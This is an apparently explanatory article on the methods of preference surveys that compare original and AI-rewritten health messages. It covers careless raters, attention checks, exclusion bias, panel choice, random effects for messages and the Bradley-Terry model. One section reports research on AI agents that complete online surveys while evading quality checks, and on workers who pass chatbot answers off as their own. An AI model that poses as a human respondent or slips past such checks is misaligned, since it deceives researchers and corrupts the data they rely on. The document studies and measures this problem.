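A person can choose between two messages without reading either, whereas a language model judging the pair processes both. Online panels usually pay a fixed amount per survey, so respondents who rush earn more per hour than those who read. Even careful raters' preferences can be misleading if the raters differ from the message's intended audience.

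### What careless answers do to a win rate

Suppose a share c of the raters answer carelessly. If p is the rewrite's win rate among attentive raters and q is a careless rater's chance of choosing the rewrite, then

observed win rate = (1 - c)p + cq

If attentive raters choose the rewrite 60% of the time, and 30% of all raters click at random, the survey will show

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.57

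Random clicking pulls the result towards 50% but can't reverse it. It also makes the survey more expensive, because smaller leads take more raters to detect. If random clicking shrinks a 10-point lead to 7 points, the survey needs about twice as many raters, since the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead.

Careless raters with a fixed habit do more damage. Suppose attentive raters have no preference, the careless 30% always click the first text, and the rewrite comes first in four of six pairs, as it did in the vaccine survey. The careless raters then choose the rewrite two thirds of the time:

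0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.55

The rewrites appear ahead even though the raters who read them were evenly split. If the software randomizes the order separately for each rater, q returns to 0.50 and the result to 50%, so counterbalancing removes this error without excluding any raters.

Raters like these could account for the vaccine survey's whole position effect. Someone who always picks the first message at strength 4 gives the rewrite a score of 4 when it comes first and -4 when it comes second. If a quarter of the respondents did this and everyone else ignored position, rewrites would average 2.00 points more in first place than in second, which is the gap between the published averages. Gullison and Fu write that people may be choosing the first message because "they are not responding properly to the survey". But all of these respondents would have had to pass the survey's checks.

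Estimates of c vary widely. Justin Sulik, who studies online research methods, expects 5 to 10% of responses to be junk, depending on the platform, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026). In a 2026 presentation, CloudResearch, which recruits respondents and sells tools for screening them, reported flagging 18 to 32% of respondents on three common platforms as problematic or fraudulent.

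### What each check catches

| Check | Who it catches | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item, such as "Select 'strongly agree'" | People who click without reading the question | People who read instructions but skim the messages |
| Comprehension question about a message or the task | People who didn't understand it | People who search the text for the answer and read nothing else |
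| Repeated pair, with the order reversed | People who click at random or always on one side | Random clickers who happen to repeat their choice |
| Completion time | People who finish faster than anyone could read | People who leave the page open while doing something else |
| Duplicate internet address | One person who answers repeatedly over the same connection | One person who answers over several connections |
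| Bot score | Programs whose behaviour on the page looks automated | Inattentive people, and programs that behave more like people |

The vaccine survey's "comprehension test" belongs in the first row, so nobody had to show that they had understood a vaccine message.

A single instructed-response item can exclude many participants. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life, and a Psychologically Rich Life* (2026), a psychology study, showed participants two short lines of text and asked them to type only the highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capital letters. The study excluded 69 of 509 people for a wrong or blank answer.

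Some careless raters pass a multiple-choice attention check by luck. Suppose 40 of 200 raters click at random, the check has five options, and 3% of attentive raters answer it wrong. About 8 careless and 155 attentive raters pass, so the careless share falls from 20% to 5%. A second check of the same kind would leave one or two careless raters but also remove four or five attentive ones.

Pass rates also depend on the type of attention check. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) used two bogus items, which have an obviously right answer, and one instructional manipulation check, which hides an unusual request inside a longer instruction. Far more people passed the bogus items. The instructional check came in the final block of the survey, so fatigue may explain part of the difference. Some of those who failed were probably conscientious people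 whose attention lapsed. Sulik makes this point about attention checks in general and notes that attention lapses even when people watch films for pleasure.

Attention checks also miss people who know enough English to follow "select option 3" but not enough to tell whether a tweet sounds friendly or pushy. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts that had a history of bad data and were supposed to belong to Americans. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian names. In video interviews, the researchers met people who spoke little English and took surveys for the money.

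A comprehension question tests more directly whether raters read the messages. For a message about free flu shots, the survey could ask when the clinic closes. But raters who expect such questions will study the messages for facts, which may help whichever version has more of them. Asking only once, after the last pair, avoids this.

Control pairs test raters' judgement directly. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* added 10% more pairs in which one argument was evidently weak or invalid but looked like the others. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed more than a quarter of these pairs or saw none of them, which removed 16 workers. Persuasive-Pairs used a similar rule. A control pair works only if everyone would find the weak text weak. If the researchers merely prefer the other text, the rule excludes people for having different taste.

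Repeated pairs need the same caution. A rater who always clicks the first text will contradict themselves every time the order is reversed, and a rater who clicks at random will do so half the time. An attentive rater who sees no difference between the texts may also contradict themselves, so repeats are more useful for estimating how reliable the whole sample is than for deciding whom to exclude.

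Completion time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A 30-word tweet and its 35-word rewrite take about 16 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults. Six such pairs take about 98 seconds, before any clicking, so anyone who finishes the survey in 40 seconds can't have read the messages. Respondents' pay is typically $6 to $12 an hour, according to Nature's *How to stop the survey-taking AI chatbots that threaten to upend social science* (2026). At $6 an hour, the vaccine survey's 10 cents pays for one minute, so with tweets of that length, a worker had to skip some of the reading to earn even that rate.

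Researchers often set time limits relative to how long other respondents took. *A dataset on radical and extremist attitudes in Europe* (2026) flagged 154 people who took less than 30% of the median time and 912 who took more than three times the median. The researchers found no evidence that either group lowered the quality of the data, so they kept the flagged responses and let users of the data decide whether to drop them.

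Duplicate addresses and bot scores are used to check who is answering, not how carefully they answer. A shared address may mean that one person answered twice, or that two people live or work in the same place. Bot scores and similar tests have become less dependable. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) warns that advanced bots can now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, and answer open-ended questions.

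### Whom the exclusions remove

The vaccine survey dropped about 31% of its responses. Removing careless answers makes a result more accurate, but people who fail checks may be older, less fluent in English or less interested in vaccines than the rest, and a health department wants to reach them too.

A reader can work out how much the missing people could change a result. Suppose the remaining 69% of raters choose the rewrite 55% of the time. If the excluded people would have chosen it 40% of the time after reading properly, the rate for everyone is

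0.69 × 0.55 + 0.31 × 0.40 = 0.50

If they would have chosen it 60% of the time, the rate is 57%. So even a moderate difference between the two groups could erase a 5-point lead.

*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data in 2024* points out that dropping people who fail attention checks does not guarantee that the rest were paying attention. It suggests testing the same people a second time, since unreliable raters will give different answers.

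Researchers should fix their exclusion rules before they see any results. The vaccine survey used four rules. A researcher who could apply or skip each one would have 16 possible samples, even with fixed cut-offs for the duplicate and bot scores. The win rates in those samples would differ by chance, and the researcher could easily find reasons to prefer the sample with the best one. Nothing suggests that Gullison and Fu did this, and their main result was not significant. But they don't report how many responses each rule removed or what cut-offs they used, so readers can't check how much the result depends on those choices.

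The timing of a check matters too, especially when researchers randomly assign people to read either the original or the rewrite. Suppose each group has 50 vaccine supporters, who rate their willingness to get a shot at 80 out of 100, and 50 sceptics, who rate it at 20. Neither message changes anyone's mind, so both groups average 50. Everyone who reads the original passes a check placed after the message. The rewrite's exclamation marks irritate the sceptics, and 20 of them stop reading and fail. The average among those who remain is

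(50 × 80 + 30 × 20) / 80 = 57.5

The rewrite now seems to have raised willingness by 7.5 points, although its only effect was to remove sceptics from the sample. Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, but the exclusions undid that, and a larger sample would not fix it.

In a pairwise test, every rater sees both versions, so excluding raters can't unbalance separate groups. An attention check late in the survey can still remove votes selectively, because raters who dislike the rewrites may be more likely to lose patience and fail it. A check used to exclude raters is therefore safest before the first pair, where the messages can't affect who passes. Later checks can show how attention changed during the survey. If researchers also use them to exclude raters, they should report the result with and without those raters.

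### Programs that take surveys

Attention checks rest on the assumption that only a person who is reading can pass them. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published evidence against this assumption in the journal PNAS. He built an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself) that completed surveys coherently and evaded the usual quality checks. Westwood calls the threat to online surveys "potentially existential" in the abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

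Companies that run panels, and researchers who work with them, replied that the threat is possible but not yet common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent inside a panel would also need a believable account history and would have to get past the company's monitoring. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. PNAS rejected their reply. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

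The panel company Verasight, in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), concedes that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people and could bias a survey without anyone noticing. Evidence that this has already happened is harder to find. Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, withdrew their earlier evidence of bots on Prolific after a critic showed that the signs they had relied on were insufficient. They still warn that online studies are vulnerable, because bots they created through prompting alone could complete three typical experiments.

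In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected AI agents in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged responses were poor, like those of older scripted bots, but the language-model agents that the researchers ran themselves did better than people on nearly every measure.

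Prolific funded that study and supplied the detection tool. In a test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

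Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first had 211 people take the survey in person, then kept the five tests that people rarely failed but commercial AI agents often failed.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
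| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group is not statistically significant. These rates are higher than Gordon and colleagues' partly because people can also fail the tests, for example by pasting in an answer they looked up. The rates are therefore better read as the share of responses that are suspicious than as the share that came from machines.

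Suspicious responses can change a result. Zhang and colleagues asked all respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After they removed the responses flagged as suspicious, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

An expert who knew all five tests built an agent that escaped detection, although it did not try to pass one of them. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run and participants earned $1, so using it would have lost money. This financial deterrent will weaken as models become cheaper.

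### People who ask a chatbot

A person can also read the survey and let a chatbot answer some of it. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions. The 5% of users who used it on studies most often accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

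About half of the assisted submissions, or roughly one submission in 200, involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, the kind a preference survey collects. The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, and the researchers did not have those histories. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because not everyone there uses ChatGPT every week.

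Surveys that ask people to write have a bigger problem, because participants can submit text composed by a model. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, analysed the typing of 928 people in three Prolific studies from 2025. About 9% submitted text that they had probably not composed themselves. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, although people also do this for reasons other than using a model. If a preference survey asks raters to explain their choices, a model will probably write some of the explanations, even if the raters make the choices themselves.

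In the formula for careless answers, a chatbot's answers can be worse than random clicks. Suppose attentive raters have no preference, but a chatbot likes the rewrite's style and chooses it 90% of the time. If 10% of answers come from chatbots, the rewrite's win rate is

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.54

Counterbalancing doesn't remove this error, because the chatbot tends to choose the rewrite in either position. If chatbots gave 1% of the answers, the win rate would be 50.4%, which no survey of ordinary size could distinguish from an even split. AI answers are therefore a minor source of error on a well-run panel for now. At the failure rates found on Mechanical Turk, they could have produced a convincing false result.

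### Choosing a panel

Nobody can repeat the vaccine survey on Mechanical Turk, where it first ran, because the platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). But many published preference studies recruited raters there, so the platform's strengths and weaknesses still affect how far readers can trust those studies.

Tasks on Mechanical Turk often paid only a few cents, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), but some people did them full-time. One was Krystal Kauffman, who wrote *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). She turned to the platform when illness meant she had to work from home. Low pay didn't always mean bad data. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) cites early work in which personality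 questionnaires were about as reliable on Mechanical Turk as in person, even when workers earned one cent.

Quality later declined, according to research cited in *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis* (2025), and choosing workers with high approval ratings did not solve the problem. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation across six online recruitment platforms* (2026) explains that careless workers keep good ratings because academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes, however badly. Prolific's approval ratings have a similar weakness. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were written under instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

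Prolific still did better in direct comparisons. In the mobile data-collection study, its participants passed an average of 2.79 of three attention checks, compared with 2.52 on Pollfish, 2.36 on Qualtrics and 2.28 on Mechanical Turk. Gordon and colleagues found that panels that recruit and manage their own members, as Prolific does, gave better data than marketplaces that buy respondents from many suppliers. The gap between the two was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or AI help.

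Better panels can also be cheaper once a researcher discards the bad responses. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026) that a respondent in the same study who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific has an interest in this comparison, and the ratio depends on the threshold, but it is sensible to compare the cost of usable responses rather than all responses.

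Members of these panels are practised survey-takers. The 408 workers Sehgal and colleagues observed had made about 1,750 submissions each. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* recruited people with at least 5,000 completed tasks. Experience helps raters follow instructions, but they also learn to recognise attention checks, so they can pass one and still skim the messages. They may also have read far more survey messages about vaccines than the public.

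For a probability-based panel, the company instead draws people at random, for example from a list of postal addresses, and invites them to join. Nobody can sign up uninvited, which makes it hard to enter with fake accounts, and the panel includes people who would never look for paid surveys. Many of those invited decline, so the panel still doesn't perfectly represent the population, and recruiting this way costs more. Westwood suggests that researchers may have to return to samples drawn from addresses if AI makes open panels unusable.

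A good opt-in panel is usually enough for comparing a dozen draft tweets. A random sample is worth paying for when a department needs to know what share of the public prefers a message, or when it has reason to think people who join panels react differently from those who don't.

### When the raters are not the audience

Many experimental results hold up in samples that don't resemble the public. The comparison of six recruitment platforms cites Berinsky and colleagues, who reproduced well-known biases in judgement on Mechanical Turk even though its workers leaned liberal and very few were older adults. It also cites Crump and colleagues, whose results on tasks that depend on precise timing were, with few exceptions, comparable to those from traditional samples.

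Such effects carry over because they are similar in most people. If young and old raters both choose a rewrite 60% of the time, a sample with too few older people will still give 60%. The mix of raters matters only when groups react differently, and vaccine messages are a likely case. Suppose people who accept vaccines choose an enthusiastic rewrite 60% of the time, while the vaccine-hesitant choose it only 40% of the time because it sounds pushy. In a sample in which one person in ten is hesitant, the win rate is

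0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.58

A department that wants to persuade hesitant people would adopt the rewrite on this evidence, although they prefer the original.

The vaccine survey can't rule this out. Gullison and Fu found no significant differences in scores by age, race, gender or education, but they did not ask whether respondents were vaccinated or what they thought of vaccines. If a tenth of the 138 respondents were hesitant, about 14 people would have made 84 choices in total, with a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. Weighting the answers to count people from under-represented groups more heavily wouldn't help, because it works only for characteristics that the survey recorded.

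The remedy is to recruit the people the message is for, as Ballot and colleagues did when they looked for participants with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. If one panel member in ten is hesitant, finding 200 of them means screening about 2,000. The screening is better done in a separate, earlier survey, because a question about vaccines just before the messages may prompt people to answer as sceptics. The screening question also shouldn't reveal which answer leads to more paid work. The problem respondents in Litman's research said yes more often than no, possibly to qualify for studies. The qualifying answer is harder to guess if the survey asks which of several vaccines someone would accept and mixes that question with others about diet and exercise.

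## From individual choices to a general claim

Even when suitable raters read every word, a survey records only their choices between particular texts. Researchers usually draw a much broader claim from those choices, such as that ChatGPT improves vaccine messages. How well a win rate supports that claim depends on how many raters took part and how many messages they compared.

### How many choices it takes

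When a win rate is near 50%, its standard error is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of independent choices. The margin of error is about twice that, or 10 points for 100 choices and 5 for 400.

Reliably detecting a preference takes more. If the true win rate is 55%, the number of choices that gives a survey an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

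The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must be from 50% to count as significant. The 0.84 is how many more standard errors the true win rate must be from 50% to raise the chance of a significant result from 50% to 80%. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 190 choices, while detecting one of 52.5% takes about 3,100.

If 130 people judge six pairs each, they also make 780 choices, but these are not independent. Someone who dislikes exclamation marks will vote against most of the rewrites, so their sixth choice adds less information than a new person's first. If each person makes k choices, and any two of them have a correlation of r, then

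equivalent independent choices = total choices / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

With r = 0.1, the 780 choices are worth 520 independent ones. If 26 people had each judged 30 pairs instead, the 780 choices would be worth only 200.

Choices about the same message are related too, because everyone reads the same wording. If a rewrite contains an irritating phrase, all 130 people who judge it see that phrase. This often weakens the evidence for a general claim far more than repeated choices by the same rater do, because so many choices share each message.

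### Why the number of messages matters

Suppose rewrites win 55% of the time on average, but the true win rate varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some rewrites would win 65% however many people judged them, and others 45%. A survey of six messages has drawn six of these win rates, and their average has a standard error of

10 / √6 ≈ 4.1 points

That is the minimum however many people are recruited, because adding people measures the six win rates more precisely but doesn't show how a seventh rewrite would do. With fifty messages, the minimum falls to 10 / √50, or 1.4 points.

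| Messages | Standard error with 780 choices | Standard error with unlimited choices | Choices needed for an 80% chance of detecting 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 points | 4.1 points | No number is enough |
| 20 | 2.9 points | 2.2 points | No number is enough |
| 50 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | About 2,100 |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point | About 1,140 |

The table leaves out differences between raters. Including them would raise every figure. With fewer than 32 messages, this survey can't reach an 80% chance of detecting the preference, however many people take part.

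The usual calculation leaves out this variation, so chance can produce what looks like a general effect. If rewrites have no advantage on average, a test that treats 780 choices about six messages as independent will still give a significant result 43% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 choices, the rate rises to 81%. The preference it detects is real for those six texts, but it is a mistake to attribute it to AI rewriting in general.

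Psychologists have warned about this problem for decades, going back to Clark (1973), as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) note in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*. They show that analyses are substantially biased if they ignore variation between participants or between stimuli, the items participants respond to. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that false positives could occur at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. In communication research, Jackson and Jacobs (1983) called for using several messages in each condition and treating messages as a source of random variation in the analysis, as Brashers and Jackson (1999) recount in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*.

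The vaccine survey's published scores show how much this can matter. Four rewrites averaged 0.789 and two averaged -1.210. Even if the scores within each group had been identical, the six would have a standard deviation of 1.03, which gives a standard error of

1.03 / √6 ≈ 0.42

This standard error is nearly three times the 0.146 calculated from respondents alone. With only six messages, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from about -1.0 to 1.2. If every respondent had marked a strength of 3, that range would correspond to win rates from 34% to 70%. Some of the spread may come from position, but the survey still rules out very little about ChatGPT's vaccine messages in general.

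A better design spreads the same number of ratings over more messages. In one part of *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), each participant rated 30 pairs of health messages, drawn at random from a pool of 600. Each pair received about four ratings, which is far too few to judge any one pair but can be enough to estimate an average over all of them.

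The scope of the claim also depends on how the messages were chosen. A random sample of all the tweets a health department posted last year supports a claim about that department's tweets. If a researcher instead picks fifty tweets because they look dull, the results support a claim about dull tweets. Ten rewrites of one tweet still provide a sample of only one original. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new messages as well as new people. Showing the same six vaccine tweets to another 138 people would test only whether they agree with the first group about those tweets.

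### The Bradley-Terry model

Win rates become hard to compare when a message has more than two versions, such as an original and rewrites from three prompts, because a version may win often just by facing weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each text a positive strength, α, and sets the probability that text i beats text j at

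P = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ)

If three versions have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, the first beats the second 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 60% of the time. The model predicts that the first beats the third 69% of the time, even if nobody compared those two. Software finds the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable.

With λ as the natural logarithm of α, the same model takes its logistic form:

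ln(P / (1 - P)) = λᵢ - λⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of choosing text i, which is 0 when the two texts are equally strong. These odds depend only on the difference between the texts' strengths, so the model can't show whether raters liked either text. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

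For a survey of originals and rewrites, a researcher can replace the difference in strength with an average preference and add terms for position, rater and message:

ln(p / (1 - p)) = b + c × x + u + v

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The probability that a particular rater chooses the rewrite of a particular message |
| b | The average preference for rewrites, in log-odds |
| x | 1 if the rewrite comes first, -1 if it comes second |
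| c | The advantage of coming first, in log-odds |
| u | How much more or less this rater favours rewrites than the average rater |
| v | How much better or worse this message's rewrite does than the average rewrite |

The last two terms, u and v, are random effects. The model treats the raters and messages as samples. Under the model's assumptions, u and v each follow a bell curve around zero, and the widths of the curves are estimated from the data. The interval for b then accounts for the uncertainty that comes from surveying only a sample of raters and messages.

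If b is 0.2 and c is 0.1, an average rater chooses an average rewrite 57% of the time when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. A rater who dislikes the style of the rewrites might have a u of -0.5 and choose an average rewrite about 43% of the time with position balanced. A standard deviation of 0.4 in v corresponds to roughly the 10 points assumed above. Turner and Firth's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes software that can fit an order effect and random effects.

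Researchers can add other terms in the same way. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adds length and formatting in its analysis of votes from the French website compar:IA. It warns that each AI model's remaining strength still includes everything the researchers didn't measure, so it is not a measure of pure skill.

The model can also handle ties and strength ratings without assuming that a 5 counts five times as much as a 1. It estimates from the data how large a difference people need before they move from one answer to the next. Cattelan shows this with the closely related Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. The data come from 303 students in Vienna who chose between universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. If ties count as half a win, the model gives London a 66% chance of being preferred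 to Paris. If ties are a separate answer, it gives 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference.

A simple win rate is enough for many surveys. When each original has only one rewrite, each text has only one opponent, so estimating a separate strength for each text adds nothing. If every message gets the same number of raters and appears equally often in both orders, a researcher can average the messages' win rates. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the win rates divided by the square root of the number of messages. The same calculation on how often each rater chose the rewrite gives a second standard error. Adding the squares of the two and taking the square root gives a slightly cautious combined standard error. The full model is more useful when the numbers of raters or orderings are uneven, or when a message has several versions.

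Leaving out the position term does little harm when the judges are people and the orders are balanced, but it can matter a lot when the judges are language models. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that averaging over both orders still makes a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. For texts of nearly equal quality, the estimated sensitivity is about 1 - D² times the true sensitivity, where D is the judge's probability of picking the first of two equal texts minus its probability of picking the second. For people who pick the first text 53% of the time, D is 0.06 and the estimate is less than half a percent too low. For a model that picks the first text 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimate is only about 36% of the true sensitivity.

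### When raters disagree

People often disagree about which of two texts is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people on Prolific each judged ten pairs of arguments from a pool of 50 pairs. A language model wrote all the arguments, each supporting a ban on single-use plastics. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118, compared with 0.61 for Persuasive-Pairs.

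That agreement rate can be converted into a typical split. If a share s of people prefer one text in a pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability

s² + (1 - s)²

This equals 0.56 when s is about 0.67. So if two thirds of people preferred one text in every pair and one third preferred the other, the agreement rate would look close to chance. That is still a substantial preference, and with about 58 raters per pair, the researchers could often detect it.

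An average win rate can therefore be accurate even when agreement among readers is low. But low agreement does mean that one person's opinion, even that of the department's communications officer, is a poor guide to what most readers prefer. It also means that a department that adopts the winning text will often be choosing one that many readers like less.

An agreement score alone can't show why raters disagree. They may have different tastes, the texts may be almost equally good, or some raters may be clicking at random. Agreement also depends on how different the texts are. In Persuasive-Pairs, models had rewritten texts to be more or less persuasive, and the exclusion rule also raised agreement. Bamberger and colleagues' arguments were all meant to persuade readers of the same thing. Judgements of video were also fairly divided in *WorldJen* (2026), where seven annotators comparing AI-generated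 videos agreed 66.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.273.

The 56% also implies, as a rough estimate, that each pair's true win rate typically lay about 17 points from 50%, more than the 10 points assumed earlier. Win rates probably vary more between pairs of different arguments than between pairs of originals and rewrites, but 10 points doesn't seem too high an assumption.

When calculating a win rate, it is better to keep every pair, including those that raters disagree about, because a close contest is evidence that the rewrite made little difference. Removing the disputed pairs gives a clearer result but discards this evidence. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* assigned ten raters to each pair, fitted a Bradley-Terry model, and based its main chart on pairs in which at least 80% of raters agreed. If raters had no preference, about 11% of pairs would pass this filter by chance,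 and each would look like a decisive win. The paper also shows how the ranking changes with the filter.

### How much message design usually matters

Studies of persuasion give reason to expect small effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis examined one choice a writer can make, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The studies measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, so they concern actual persuasiveness.

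The typical effect was a correlation (r) of about 0.10 between the version people saw and how far they were persuaded. If half of all readers follow a recommendation, an r of 0.10 means that about 55% follow it after reading the more persuasive version and 45% after reading the other. Because r measures the difference between the two versions, both could work well even when r is small.

The effects also varied widely from study to study. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall. A confidence interval only shows where the average effect is likely to be.

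| Choice | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| More intense language | 0.018 | -0.195 to 0.230 |
| A specific recommendation instead of a general one | 0.101 | -0.158 to 0.347 |
| Humour | 0.119 | -0.300 to 0.500 |
| More evidence | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

In 28 of the 30 cases, the interval included both positive and negative effects, so a choice that helps on average can still backfire. Humour, for example, helped on average, but the next humorous message could plausibly be much more or much less persuasive than a serious one. The result for intense language is a reason for caution about rewrites that mainly add exclamation marks and urgency.

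Specifying the audience or the situation hardly helped. The typical effect was 0.07 under one specified condition and 0.06 under two, and nearly all of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. So when a researcher finds no overall advantage and suggests that rewriting works for long messages or young readers, they are proposing a kind of effect that is rarely large and consistent.

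Detecting an r of 0.10 with 80% power takes 780 participants, according to O'Keefe and Hoeken, but the median study had 161. A study with 161 participants has about a one in four chance of detecting the effect. It also needs an observed r of at least 0.155 for significance, so any significant result in the right direction overstates a true effect of 0.10 by more than half. These 780 participants each see one version, while the 780 choices calculated earlier are each between two texts, so the matching numbers don't make the two designs equivalent.

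A rewrite changes several features at once, and O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence that such effects add up. A preference survey may also find larger differences than these studies did, since side-by-side comparison can exaggerate small ones. Even so, if rewrites win 55% of the time on average and their true win rates vary between messages with a standard deviation of 10 points, most readers would prefer the original for about three messages in ten. A department with one important message should therefore test that message, even after a good general result.

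### Wins that aren't there

It is wrong to report a non-significant lead as a small advantage, as Gullison and Fu did with "rated slightly higher", and just as wrong to call the versions equally good. To support a claim of equivalence, a researcher has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between 47% and 53%.

When the average is unimpressive, people often focus on the messages that did well. Gullison and Fu write that the high ratings of certain messages suggest that ChatGPT's versions are "highly effective in certain cases". They also say that four rewrites were rated significantly higher than their originals, but the test they report compares the six messages with one another. Such a test can be significant because two rewrites did badly, even if none of the other four reliably beat its original.

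The highest win rate in a survey usually includes some luck. Suppose 130 people judge each message, the average win rate is 55%, and one rewrite wins 70%. If true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate of that rewrite's true win rate is about 68%. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, the best estimate is about 60%, because luck explains most of the rewrite's lead over the average. The random effect for message makes this correction automatically, and a new group of raters can check it.

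Separate tests for each message add another risk. If none of six rewrites differs from its original, the chance that at least one test falls below the 5% threshold is

1 - 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.8% for six. The count should include every analysis that could have been reported as the main result, such as separate results by age or message length.

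OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a comparison of articles and chatbots produced with the company's model against articles by professional writers, based on readers' political opinions. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve instances. OpenAI had reason to care about the model's best performances because it was assessing risk. Without an overall advantage, though, those three results don't show that AI generally improves on human writing.

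Preregistration makes selective reporting easier to detect. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that names the main question, the numbers of raters and messages, the exclusion rules and the exact analysis. They can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those findings as exploratory. Preregistration doesn't fix a weak design, such as a survey that tests only six messages.

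### What a report must state

A reader needs the following details to judge a claim that rewrites are more persuasive:

- where the originals came from, how many there were and how the researchers chose them
- the model and its version, the full prompt, and how many drafts the researchers generated and rejected
- the full text of every pair, with its word counts and any changes in content
- the exact question and answer options, and how ties and strength ratings entered the score
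- what raters knew about AI's involvement, and whether they could identify the rewrites
- how the software assigned the order, and each message's win rate in each position
- the panel, the pay, the dates and the number of responses each exclusion rule removed
- the number of raters, choices per rater and choices per message
- the overall win rate, with an interval that allows for differences between both raters and messages
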